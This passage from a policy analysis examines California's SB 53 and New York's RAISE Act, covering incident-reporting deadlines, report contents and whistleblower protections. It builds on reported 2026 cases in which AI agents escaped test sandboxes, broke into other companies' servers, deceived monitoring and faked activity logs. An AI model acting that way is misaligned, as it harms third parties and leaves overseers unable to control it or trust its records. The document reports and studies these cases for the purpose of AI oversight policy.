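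The intrusion itself is most naturally treated as discovered on 20 July. Under New York's limit, a report would then have been due two days after OpenAI's public statement, and under California's, two weeks after it. Officials could have read about the attack on 16 July, on Hugging Face's website, but they would not have learned whose models were responsible.

The shorter deadline is more useful than it looks from these dates, because OpenAI went public unusually fast, a day after making the connection. If a company waited longer to go public, a 72-hour report could reach officials well before the news did. A 15-day report could too, if the company stayed silent long enough.

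A report would have come before the damage only if the deadline had run from one of the earlier dates. A report on the events of 5 July would have been due on 8 July under New York's 72-hour deadline, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face. Under California's deadline, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. A report on the activity that the internal team saw in May would have arrived before the intrusion under either deadline.

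However, there was no intrusion to report at those points. OpenAI would have been telling the state that agents had broken rules inside its own systems, and SB 53 requires companies to report that only if all the conditions for deception are met. It is also unclear whether a company has discovered an incident when one team has seen part of it and the people in charge do not understand what it means. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would therefore have mattered less in this case than requiring reports of near misses.

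Even an early report would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs and let the tests continue, though they had far more information than any state office would have received.

### The other cases of 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion was one of several such incidents. On 20 July, the day before its admission about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. KQED warned that week that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had no such incidents. Within about two months, Meta and Google had both confirmed incidents of their own, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

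| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it | Known report to a US state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a message board | May | 4 September | Reuters | None |
| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry | May | 11 September | Independent security researchers | None |
| An unreleased OpenAI model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub | By 20 July | 20 July | OpenAI | None |
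| Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during security tests | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | None |
| A Meta model hacked another company during testing | By August | August | Meta confirmed it | None |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing | By September | September | Google confirmed it | None |

The last column is weak evidence, because California keeps incident reports confidential and a company could have filed one voluntarily. But Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German website incidents.

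Anthropic's cases show how odd the deception requirement can be. By September the company had disclosed a fourth intrusion, and its review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found no attempt at concealment in any of the four. A model that breaks into several companies without hiding anything from its developer does not meet the condition unless it also injures someone or causes a catastrophe, no matter how much it harms the companies. Yet concealing its actions might be enough to meet the condition, even if the model never touches anyone else's systems. Concealment is a good reason to worry about a model, but California also has an interest in hearing about break-ins that a model didn't conceal.

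The two incidents that someone other than OpenAI disclosed first took the longest to become public, more than three months each. OpenAI disputes part of the account of the RubyGems incident. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. A legal duty could add most in cases like these, since officials would not have to depend on a company's willingness to publish or on outsiders happening to find the evidence. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

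### What OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI did notify a government about the Hugging Face intrusion. European Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). OpenAI can't have given them much advance notice, because it linked its models to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day.

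Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents must reach the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Act's maximum fines are far higher than California's $1 million. Reuters reports that they range from €7.5 million or 1.5 percent of turnover to €35 million or 7 percent, depending on the violation. But the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August, after OpenAI had first informed the Commission, so the threat of an immediate fine can't fully explain the company's openness.

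Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applied to the intrusion, because the Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting duty for that reason. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) takes the opposite view but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to MLex (2026), but it is unclear whether it applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. SB 53 avoids this problem because it covers frontier models whether or not they are on the market.

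OpenAI also reported incidents selectively. Euractiv found that it had filed no formal report on either the RubyGems or the German website incident, and suggested that the company might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. An earlier Brussels Times article, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Given Euractiv's later account, that report was probably about Hugging Face. The EU's definition is broader than California's, but both leave the company to make the first judgement about whether an incident qualifies.

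The EU and California differed most clearly in how they followed up. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient. It sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. In California, Cal OES had concluded that OpenAI did not need to report anything, and it was left to the attorney general to open an investigation.

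## What a report contains and who may read it

If the Hugging Face intrusion had met California's definition, OpenAI would have had to send Cal OES a very short document. New York's law requires the same contents, and officials in both states have much the same duties after receiving a report. The two laws differ more on when a report is due and whom officials may show it to. Both also create a second channel, which has received less attention, through which large developers regularly summarise the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally.

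### What starts the clock

California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, according to the text of the reporting section on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. This is looser than the 15 days "of the incident" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, because a company may discover an incident long after it happens. The reporting section doesn't define discovery, which could mean the moment an engineer sees the problem or the moment the company's lawyers decide it meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

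New York's wording resolves part of this. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) gives the final text, under which a developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The deadline presumably runs from whichever comes first. A company nearly always learns the facts before it reaches a formal conclusion, so the second trigger would have almost no effect if the company could choose the later date.

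Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an engineer finds that a model has been editing its developer's monitoring records, and on 15 March the company's lawyers conclude that the incident is reportable. In New York the report was due on 4 March if the engineer's findings were enough for a reasonable belief. In California it is due on 16 March if the company discovered the incident when the engineer did, or on 30 March if discovery came only when the lawyers finished. A company that wanted more time would favour the later California date, and might prolong the legal review to delay the deadline further.

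New York's version is better, but it helps least with deception, the category that matters most for early warning. Deciding whether a deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk takes judgement, unlike confirming a broken arm, so a company could know all the facts for months and still maintain that it never had a reasonable belief. Neither law specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, which was a difficulty at OpenAI.

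In both states, the duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's briefing paper for the August hearing on the intrusion, wrongly limits SB 53 to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller developer that relied on the paper would conclude that it never had to file a report. The paper also leaves out deception, describing reportable incidents as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

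Both laws have a faster rule for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering the danger. That could be the police or a public safety agency, depending on the incident, so the state's AI office may not be the first to hear of the most urgent cases. Alerting the local police makes sense if they are the people who can help, but neither reporting section requires them to pass the news on, and Cal OES might learn of the emergency only from the ordinary report two weeks later. The ordinary deadline is "subject to" the emergency rule, which leaves some doubt about whether the company must still file that report. It presumably must, because otherwise the most serious incidents would be missing from the state's records.

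### Four entries on a form

Both states require the same four entries in a report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether internal use of a frontier model was involved. Officials can't tell from these entries whether a report arrived on time, because they give the date of the incident rather than the date it was discovered. The entries also leave out which model was involved, whether the danger has passed, what the company has done about it and whether it has warned the people affected.

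A report on the Hugging Face intrusion could have met the requirements in a few sentences. OpenAI would have written that between 11 and 13 July, agents running on its models left a test environment and broke into another company's servers, that the agents had deceived OpenAI's monitoring in a way that met the statutory test, and that the models were in internal use. An official reading this would know that something serious had happened and which company to call, but not how the agents got out, whether other developers' test environments had the same weakness, or whether OpenAI had stopped the tests.

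To report a deception, a company must explain in writing why the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it may later have to defend that explanation in court. The European Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but neither state's reporting section includes that assurance. A company that is unsure whether an incident qualifies therefore has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

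Both laws require the reporting mechanism to include these four entries but don't rule out others, so either office could add a field for the date of discovery or the name of the model. It is less clear whether a company would have to fill it in. New York's office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and could probably settle the question that way.

A developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it, but doesn't have to. This is a bigger weakness in New York, because developers will rarely understand an incident within the three days they have to report it. In OpenAI's case, the finding that agents had faked parts of their activity logs became public five weeks after the company admitted its role. A company in the same position could file within 72 hours, learn something similar a month later and leave its report unchanged. Arnold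 and Llerena proposed a brief notice followed by a detailed report, but New York requires only the brief notice.

Members of the public can use the same mechanism, which could be valuable because outsiders found several of the 2026 incidents before the companies disclosed them. The security researchers who traced OpenAI's agents to RubyGems could have filed a report, and so could someone at Hugging Face. But outsiders may lack information the form requires. Hugging Face didn't know at first whose models had attacked it, so it could hardly have said whether they were in internal use.

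### Summaries of risk from models in internal use

The second channel is the only part of either reporting system that doesn't depend on something going wrong. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that leads to the state's reporting portal, quotes the rule, which requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" arising from internal use of its own models. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing.

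In principle, such a summary could warn officials about a dangerous model before any incident and before the public knew the model existed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company had recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An official who had seen that number rise in quarterly summaries would have had good reason to ask questions before July.

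But SB 53 doesn't require a company to include such a number. The rule doesn't specify a summary's length, format or topics. The company doesn't have to name the models it is using, count its near misses or attach the assessment itself. A page stating that the company had assessed its internal models and found the risk acceptable might well comply. The rule asks for a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that carried out none in a given quarter seems to have nothing to summarise. A company can't easily avoid assessments altogether, since it must publish a framework for how it assesses catastrophic risk and the state can hold it to that framework. But the company writes the framework itself, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 lacks any means of verification. Officials can't easily check whether a reassuring summary reflects the full assessment.

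Quarterly summaries are also slow for a field in which trouble can develop within weeks. About six and a half weeks passed between the first sighting of unauthorised messaging at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries. A company that counted its quarters from the day SB 53 took effect would have owed a summary around 1 July, after the first warnings and before the attack. That summary would have included the messaging only if someone at OpenAI had already assessed it as a possible catastrophic risk, which probably had not happened, judging by the company's own account of how its staff responded.

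New York has an equivalent, which starts in January 2027. The wording is almost the same, except that a developer needs the DFS office's agreement for any schedule other than a quarterly one. The office could therefore refuse a developer's proposal to report once a year, whereas in California the developer could announce that schedule and Cal OES would have to argue that it was unreasonable.

### What officials may do with a report

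Officials in both states must review incident reports from developers and may review reports from the public. The laws set no deadline for a review and don't define what it involves. Neither law's reporting section requires companies to answer officials' follow-up questions. A report from the public may go unread and so be left out of the yearly summary, which covers only incidents that officials have reviewed.

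The laws differ more on what happens to the information after that.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who may see internal-use summaries | Those with "a specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" |
| Who may receive incident reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Any other governmental entity |
| Onward sharing of internal-use summaries | Not mentioned | Allowed |
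| Role of the attorney general | May pass reports on, as Cal OES may | The office must consider sending reports and summaries to the attorney general |
| Trade secrets and security | Officials must "strongly consider" the risks before sharing | Officials may consider the risks |
| Contents of the yearly report | Incidents | Incidents, other information on safety, and recommended changes to the law |

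The third row matters most for early warning. California's list of what officials may pass on includes incident reports and employees' reports of danger, but not the summaries of risk from internal use. Officials may therefore share an account of something that has already gone wrong, but nothing clearly allows them to share the document most likely to describe a danger in advance. The omission doesn't forbid sharing the summaries, and if one described something frightening, Cal OES staff could reasonably argue that the governor, whose office they belong to, had a specific need to know. But no provision would support an official who wanted to send one to the attorney general or to a federal agency that tests AI models. The complaint against OpenAI presents the 80 losses of control as something the attorney general learned of recently and from the company. That would be unsurprising even if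 OpenAI had described every one of them to Cal OES.

Caution is reasonable because these summaries may describe what a company's unreleased models can do, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. New York's legislators had the same concern but still let their office share the summaries with other governments at its discretion, in wording broad enough to cover Cal OES or the EU's AI Office. California's list of recipients doesn't clearly include other states or foreign governments, so New York could tell California about an incident more easily than the reverse.

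Both states exempt reports and summaries from public-records requests. New York's exemption for the internal-use summaries cites the law's transparency section, but the duty to send them is in the reporting section. A requester might try to exploit that mismatch, though a court would probably treat it as a drafting error. California's exemption covers reports submitted to Cal OES, so an emergency notice sent only to a city police department would need protection under some other rule.

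### Candour and learning

The usual argument for secrecy is that companies will be franker with officials if journalists, competitors and people planning lawsuits can't read their reports. Publishing a report can also help attackers. According to the Assembly's briefing paper, OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software connecting their test environment to the internet. Publishing the details within 72 hours might have shown other attackers how to use the flaw before anyone had fixed it.

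The second point is sound, but it justifies keeping technical details secret for weeks or months. Neither state's exemption expires.

Secrecy does less for frankness than the argument suggests, because the laws require so little: a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. It can make a report more candid only if the company volunteers more than it has to. The exemption also doesn't keep a report from the readers a company may fear most. The attorney general enforces SB 53 and is one of the two officials who may pass reports on, and an exemption from public-records requests does not by itself block a subpoena. A company's lawyers would probably draft the report with a future lawsuit in mind. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. That is one side's account in a lawsuit,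 and companies are more guarded once an investigation has begun, but it gives some idea of how a company writes for a reader who can sue it.

If incident reports are kept secret, other developers may not know to look for similar incidents of their own. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, described an example from the summer of 2026 at the Assembly hearing on 10 August (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). After OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests for similar incidents. It found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations, and it notified those organisations. Guru said OpenAI's decision to publish prompted the search.

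If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, any official sharing of the report would have been with other parts of government. Neither law provides for warning other developers or the people whose systems a model has broken into. An official could perhaps give companies a general alert without handing over the report, but the statute gives no guidance on whether to do so. Anthropic might have found its three cases eventually, but it would have had no particular reason to look in July.

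A company that reports confidentially can also publish, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the same hearing that the company had also begun sharing lessons about safe testing with American and British government institutes. But a reporting duty matters most for companies that would rather say nothing, and competitors can't learn from the confidential reports the laws require of them. Keeping the technical details confidential and publishing a short notice once the flaw is fixed would preserve most of the benefit of secrecy while still letting competitors learn from the incident.

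As a substitute, California requires a yearly summary. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Aggregation, which works well for thousands of hospital errors, works badly for a handful of AI companies. If Cal OES reviewed two incidents in a year, almost any useful detail would identify the developer involved, and other companies would learn very little from a summary that protected the developer. The summary would also come late, since an incident that officials review in February 2027 might not appear until the following January.

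New York's yearly report could be more useful than California's, because the office may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. That could include general lessons from the internal-use summaries, which California's report doesn't have to cover at all. The report must also include any changes to the law that the office recommends. If the definition of an incident turns out to be too narrow, the office will therefore have the job of telling legislators, a job California hasn't given to anyone. New York's first report isn't due until January 2028.

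### How many reports have arrived

As of early December 2026, neither Cal OES nor any other California body has published a count of incident reports or of internal-use summaries.

The closest anyone has come to learning how many reports the state has received was at the August hearing. Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES official who said that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, told legislators that the state had launched a secure portal. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that coordinates the state's defences against cyberattacks, runs it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the office had "gotten any reports into the portal". Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and on sharing information, and added that OpenAI had not met the threshold. He gave no number, and she then asked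 whether the thresholds were adequate.

Snow's answer suggests a no, and he had also said that the state knew of that summer's incidents through voluntary public disclosure, not through any legal obligation. But he was speaking about particular incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so his answer doesn't rule out a report on something else. He may also have thought that he couldn't discuss confidential filings in a public hearing, though giving only the total would have revealed very little.

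The silence about the summaries is harder to excuse, because they come due whether or not anything happens, while an absence of incident reports could mean that nothing reportable had happened. If each of the five to eight companies that Brookings thinks SB 53 covers had sent a summary every three months from the start of the year, Cal OES would have received between 15 and 24 by the end of September. Companies can set their own schedules, so the true number could be lower without any breach of the law. Snow told legislators only that Cal OES "can receive" quarterly summaries and that they "will assist" in identifying patterns that attackers might exploit. Two rounds would have come due by then on the default schedule, but his wording doesn't show whether Cal OES had received any summaries.

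Other parts of his testimony suggest that the system was still at an early stage. After the summer's incidents, his staff briefed frontier developers on what SB 53 requires them to report, and planned more briefings. More than seven months after the law took effect, they were still writing procedures for deciding how to respond to a report and which agencies to involve. Bauer-Kahan said the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

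The first official figure may come within weeks. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the public list of reports that agencies must submit to the legislature, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and shows nothing filed yet. If Cal OES has reviewed no incidents, the report could be a single line, though that would still tell legislators more than they learned in August. The report doesn't have to state how many internal-use summaries the office has received, so that number could stay unknown indefinitely unless legislators ask again.

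## Who is protected when they speak up

SB 53 lets some employees warn the state about dangers that their employer has no duty to report. A company must report a critical safety incident, which usually means that someone has already been hurt. An employee whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents may go to the attorney general before one happens. For example, if police foiled a nerve-agent plot that a model had assisted, the company would not have to tell the state, but it could not legally fire a safety researcher for telling the attorney general that the model would still help the next group that asked.

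*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, objects that this arrangement relies on an unclearly defined group of employees, rather than companies, to disclose catastrophic risks. Early warning depends heavily on who belongs to that group and how safe they would feel speaking up.

### Covered employees and what they may report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code as a new chapter. It defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

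The law clearly covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities and clearly excludes someone who sells subscriptions, but many employees at an AI company fall somewhere in between. The chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, slightly wider than the one that governs companies' reports. It includes thefts of model weights that only damage property, and it also applies to a frontier developer's less powerful models. LawAI argues that a broad reading could therefore cover anyone who works on information security, because protecting the weights from theft is part of that job. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only the members who deal with catastrophic risks. Courts may have to settle this, and until they do, many employees will have to guess whether the law covers them before they speak.

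A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to be right, and nobody has to have been hurt. But the danger must fit the statutory definition in both size and kind, which is hard to judge for a new technology. LawAI notes that, as the law is worded, a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, and worries that such a high and uncertain standard will discourage people from coming forward.

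The second is that the company has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and reporting. Examples include a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, a failure to report a critical safety incident and, at a large developer, a failure to follow the company's own safety plan. Such violations are much easier to judge, because the employee doesn't have to estimate casualties. LawAI considers this protection the law's major success. Before SB 53, an employee who saw a company ignore its published safety promises often had no violation of law to report.

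SB 53 protects disclosures to four kinds of recipient:

- the attorney general, including through the state's existing whistleblower hotline;
- a federal authority, which the law doesn't define and which LawAI thinks may not include members of Congress;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The list of protected recipients does not include journalists or the public, even if the danger is imminent. It also excludes Cal OES, although that agency receives companies' incident reports. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a legal violation to any government agency, including Cal OES, but it does not protect reports of a danger that breaks no law.

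People who work on government contracts have further reasons to doubt that they are protected. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's federal contract.

### What employers may not do

A frontier developer of any size may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected disclosure. It also may not make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents such a disclosure, so a confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop a safety researcher from reporting to the attorney general.

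The company must tell covered employees about these rights. It can display a notice permanently in every workplace, give new staff an equivalent notice and send one periodically to remote workers. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they all acknowledge it. The annual notice would be more useful to employees, because the company would have to decide who is covered, and anyone who had received one would have good evidence of their status in a later dispute.

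If the company retaliates, the rules of proof favour the employee. Suppose a company fires a researcher two weeks after she went to the attorney general, and blames missed deadlines. She first has to show that her disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the firing, though not necessarily the main one. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had kept quiet. Showing that she missed the deadlines would not be enough if colleagues who missed similar ones kept their jobs.

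She can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, for example to get her job back. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding whether a temporary order is just, it must also consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force if the company appeals. A temporary order could matter more to her than the final judgment, which may take years.

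It is less clear how much money she could recover. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins, but it does not mention damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises this omission and predicts further litigation over what relief is available. It also objects that the law sets no proper time limit for suing. LawAI thinks the Labor Code's existing remedies, including damages, apply. SB 53 makes its remedies additional to those in other state laws, which supports this reading.

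California's labour commissioner can fine a company only up to $10,000 for each retaliation violation, according to LawAI, because SB 53's $1 million maximum applies to the duties to publish and report. LawAI also regrets that SB 53, unlike the EU's whistleblower directive, does not protect whistleblowers' relatives. In the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI, a threat to one person's job could keep the other quiet.

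### The anonymous channel inside the company

Large frontier developers must also run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can raise the same two kinds of concern anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

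The quarterly rule could be the most useful part. A manager who wants to ignore a warning can't lawfully keep it from the board indefinitely, and directors who have read it can't easily claim later that nobody told them. But the rule still allows long delays. If someone at OpenAI had used such a channel in late May to report the agents' unauthorised messages, the company could have waited until the end of June to tell the board without breaking the rule.

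SB 53 leaves most of the design of the internal reporting channel to companies. It doesn't define "reasonable", so a company could have the channel run by its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company. It doesn't specify how to send monthly updates to someone who reports anonymously, though a website where the person logs in with a case number would work. LawAI warns that companies will often be able to work out who made a report, especially if they open the channel to only a small group, and that the law doesn't expressly forbid them to try.

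This is more serious because an employee may use the channel in "good faith", but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. The list of recipients may leave another gap. If an in-house lawyer runs the channel and is neither the employee's superior nor a covered employee, a disclosure to that lawyer might not be protected. A court would probably avoid that result, because the act requires judges to interpret it liberally.

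Outsiders may also find it hard to tell which companies must give their staff a reporting channel. As of 26 January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to have trained a frontier model and to exceed the revenue threshold. Brookings' higher estimate of how many companies SB 53 covers implies that several others meet both conditions.

### One warning from three people

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, predates SB 53 and covers employees in every industry. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to a government agency or to someone at work who can deal with it. It does not cover contractors or protect reports of danger that involve no suspected violation. SB 53 leaves this law in place, so some AI workers are protected by both laws, some by only one, and some by neither.

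Suppose a large developer in San Francisco finds that its newest model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, with help that no public source offers. The filter meant to block such requests often fails, but the company releases the model anyway. Three people have seen the test results: the safety researcher who ran the tests, a software engineer who works on customer billing, and a contractor hired to probe the model for weaknesses. All three report this to the attorney general, and the company dismisses them.

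Their position depends on whether the release broke the law. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published safety plans, so the company violated it if it committed in its plan not to release a model in this condition. If the plan doesn't cover failing filters, the release may not have broken the law.

| Who warned the attorney general | Law that protects them if the release was dangerous but legal | Law that protects them if the release broke the safety plan |
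|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | SB 53 | SB 53 and the general law |
| Billing engineer | Neither | The general law |
| Contractor | Neither | Neither |

The researcher gains most from SB 53. If the release was legal, the general law would not have protected her. Under SB 53, she can sue with the burden of proof in her favour and ask for a temporary order.

SB 53 also helps the engineer, because it made it a violation for a company to break its safety promises, and any employee may report that violation. According to LawAI, the Labor Code gives an employee like him much the same help with proof and temporary orders. But he would have to reasonably believe that the company had broken the law, and a billing engineer may never have read its safety plan. If he described only the danger, he would be taking a serious risk. He could ask the researcher to make the report instead.

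Contractors get no protection from either law. One who had worked full-time for the company for years might persuade a court that they were really an employee, but few people would want to rely on that. This gap is bad for early warning. LawAI says AI companies frequently use contractors to test their models by attacking them and to evaluate their safety, so contractors are among the people most likely to discover a dangerous ability first.

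Companies also write their own safety plans, so they partly control what most of their staff can safely report. A vaguer plan leaves the engineer with fewer breaches to report.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) imagines an employee who foresaw the agents' escape in the Hugging Face intrusion and warned a government body, and finds it unclear whether existing law would protect that person. In California, a member of OpenAI's safety staff would have had a reasonable case for protection, because a model evading its developer's control is one of the listed catastrophic risks. They would still have needed grounds to believe that the danger was large enough to meet the law's definition. A billing engineer who foresaw the same escape would have been protected only if they had a violation of law to report.

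### Is the protection an illusion?

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation by Winshell (2025) for the San Francisco Public Press, a local news site. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced this with the present, much narrower definition days before the final votes. The California study that Newsom had commissioned favoured protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. SB 1047 would also have covered contractors and advisers.

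The narrower scope disappointed some early supporters. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers from technology companies, told the San Francisco Public Press that it threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for government transparency, argued that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove in advance how much damage a risk would do.

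Under SB 53, a safety researcher can report a danger that has hurt nobody, or a false statement that may never hurt anyone. The article's most serious claim, that the law generally protects people only after harm has occurred, is a misreading. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but in the whistleblower chapter that list mainly determines who counts as a covered employee and does not limit what they may report. Rosenberg's objection is more accurate but also goes too far, because the employee needs reasonable cause, not proof.

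When the site asked Wiener whether the law protected warnings made before harm occurred, he answered, "I think it would be before or after." He was right, although Winshell presented the answer as a sign that Wiener did not know his own bill. Wiener had less support for his claim that, as far as he knew, the law was the first to protect people who report unsafe but legal practices. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways already did this and covered contractors. So did California's health care law. The protection was still new for most AI workers in California.

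Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, gave the main defence of the amendments. He said that companies had raised concerns about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that if too many people qualified for the protections, more of them would use them unfairly. The bill's supporters had therefore tried to balance protecting the public with protecting companies' secrets.

Protecting trade secrets would be a stronger reason to cover only a small group of employees if SB 53 protected leaks to the press. The law protects disclosures only to officials and to people inside the company, and it exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. A billing engineer who wrote to the attorney general would expose no more trade secrets than a safety researcher who did the same. A better reason to limit coverage is that the covered employees understand the risks and would send better-informed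 reports, which LawAI counts as an advantage. But that doesn't explain why the law excludes contractors who do the same safety work.

It is still unclear who asked for the change. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee gave the site letters from opponents who objected strongly to the early protections, but no direct correspondence with Wiener or his staff.

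The site also criticised SB 53 for not mentioning some AI companies' threats to take back shares from departing employees who criticised them. A clause that took away a safety researcher's shares for going to the attorney general would probably be unlawful under SB 53, as retaliation or as a contract that prevents a disclosure. But the act does not address penalties for public criticism, and it does not mention former employees, whom such agreements are meant to keep quiet.

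Calling these protections an "illusion" is therefore too strong for safety staff and for any employee who can point to a violation, though it is fair for contractors and for other employees who know of a danger but can't show that it is illegal.

### New York relies on its general law

The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. The final text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no section on retaliation, so the Center for Strategic and International Studies is right to list New York as an exception. Some summaries state the opposite, probably because they draw on an early draft. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported in May 2025 that the bill protected workers who disclosed a substantial risk of critical harm. The version the legislature passed in June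 no longer included this protection, according to the list of sections published by the New York State Senate.

RAISE leaves rights under other laws intact, and New York's general labour law is stronger than California's. Section 740 of that law dates from 1984, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2021) broadened it. Previously, workers had to show that their employer had broken a law and so created a substantial and specific danger. Now a reasonable belief that there is either a violation or a danger is enough, according to Vote Smart's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees from Retaliation*. The change also extended protection to independent contractors, as the bill's sponsor, State Senator Jessica Ramos, told CNYBJ, a business news site. The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic, and LawAI says that significant harm to a single person can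 be enough.

All three people in the nerve-agent example would therefore have a good claim if they worked in New York, even if the release was legal. New York protects more AI workers who warn of danger than California does, although its AI law doesn't mention whistleblowers and California's has a chapter on them. But New York doesn't match California's anonymous channel or its quarterly reports to directors. Its broader protection also may not cover most of the people who work closest to frontier models, because so many AI companies are based in California.

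### A federal bill with a lower threshold

A bill in Congress would extend protection roughly as broad as New York's to the whole country. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no further action as of 5 June 2026, despite a letter of support from 22 groups described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

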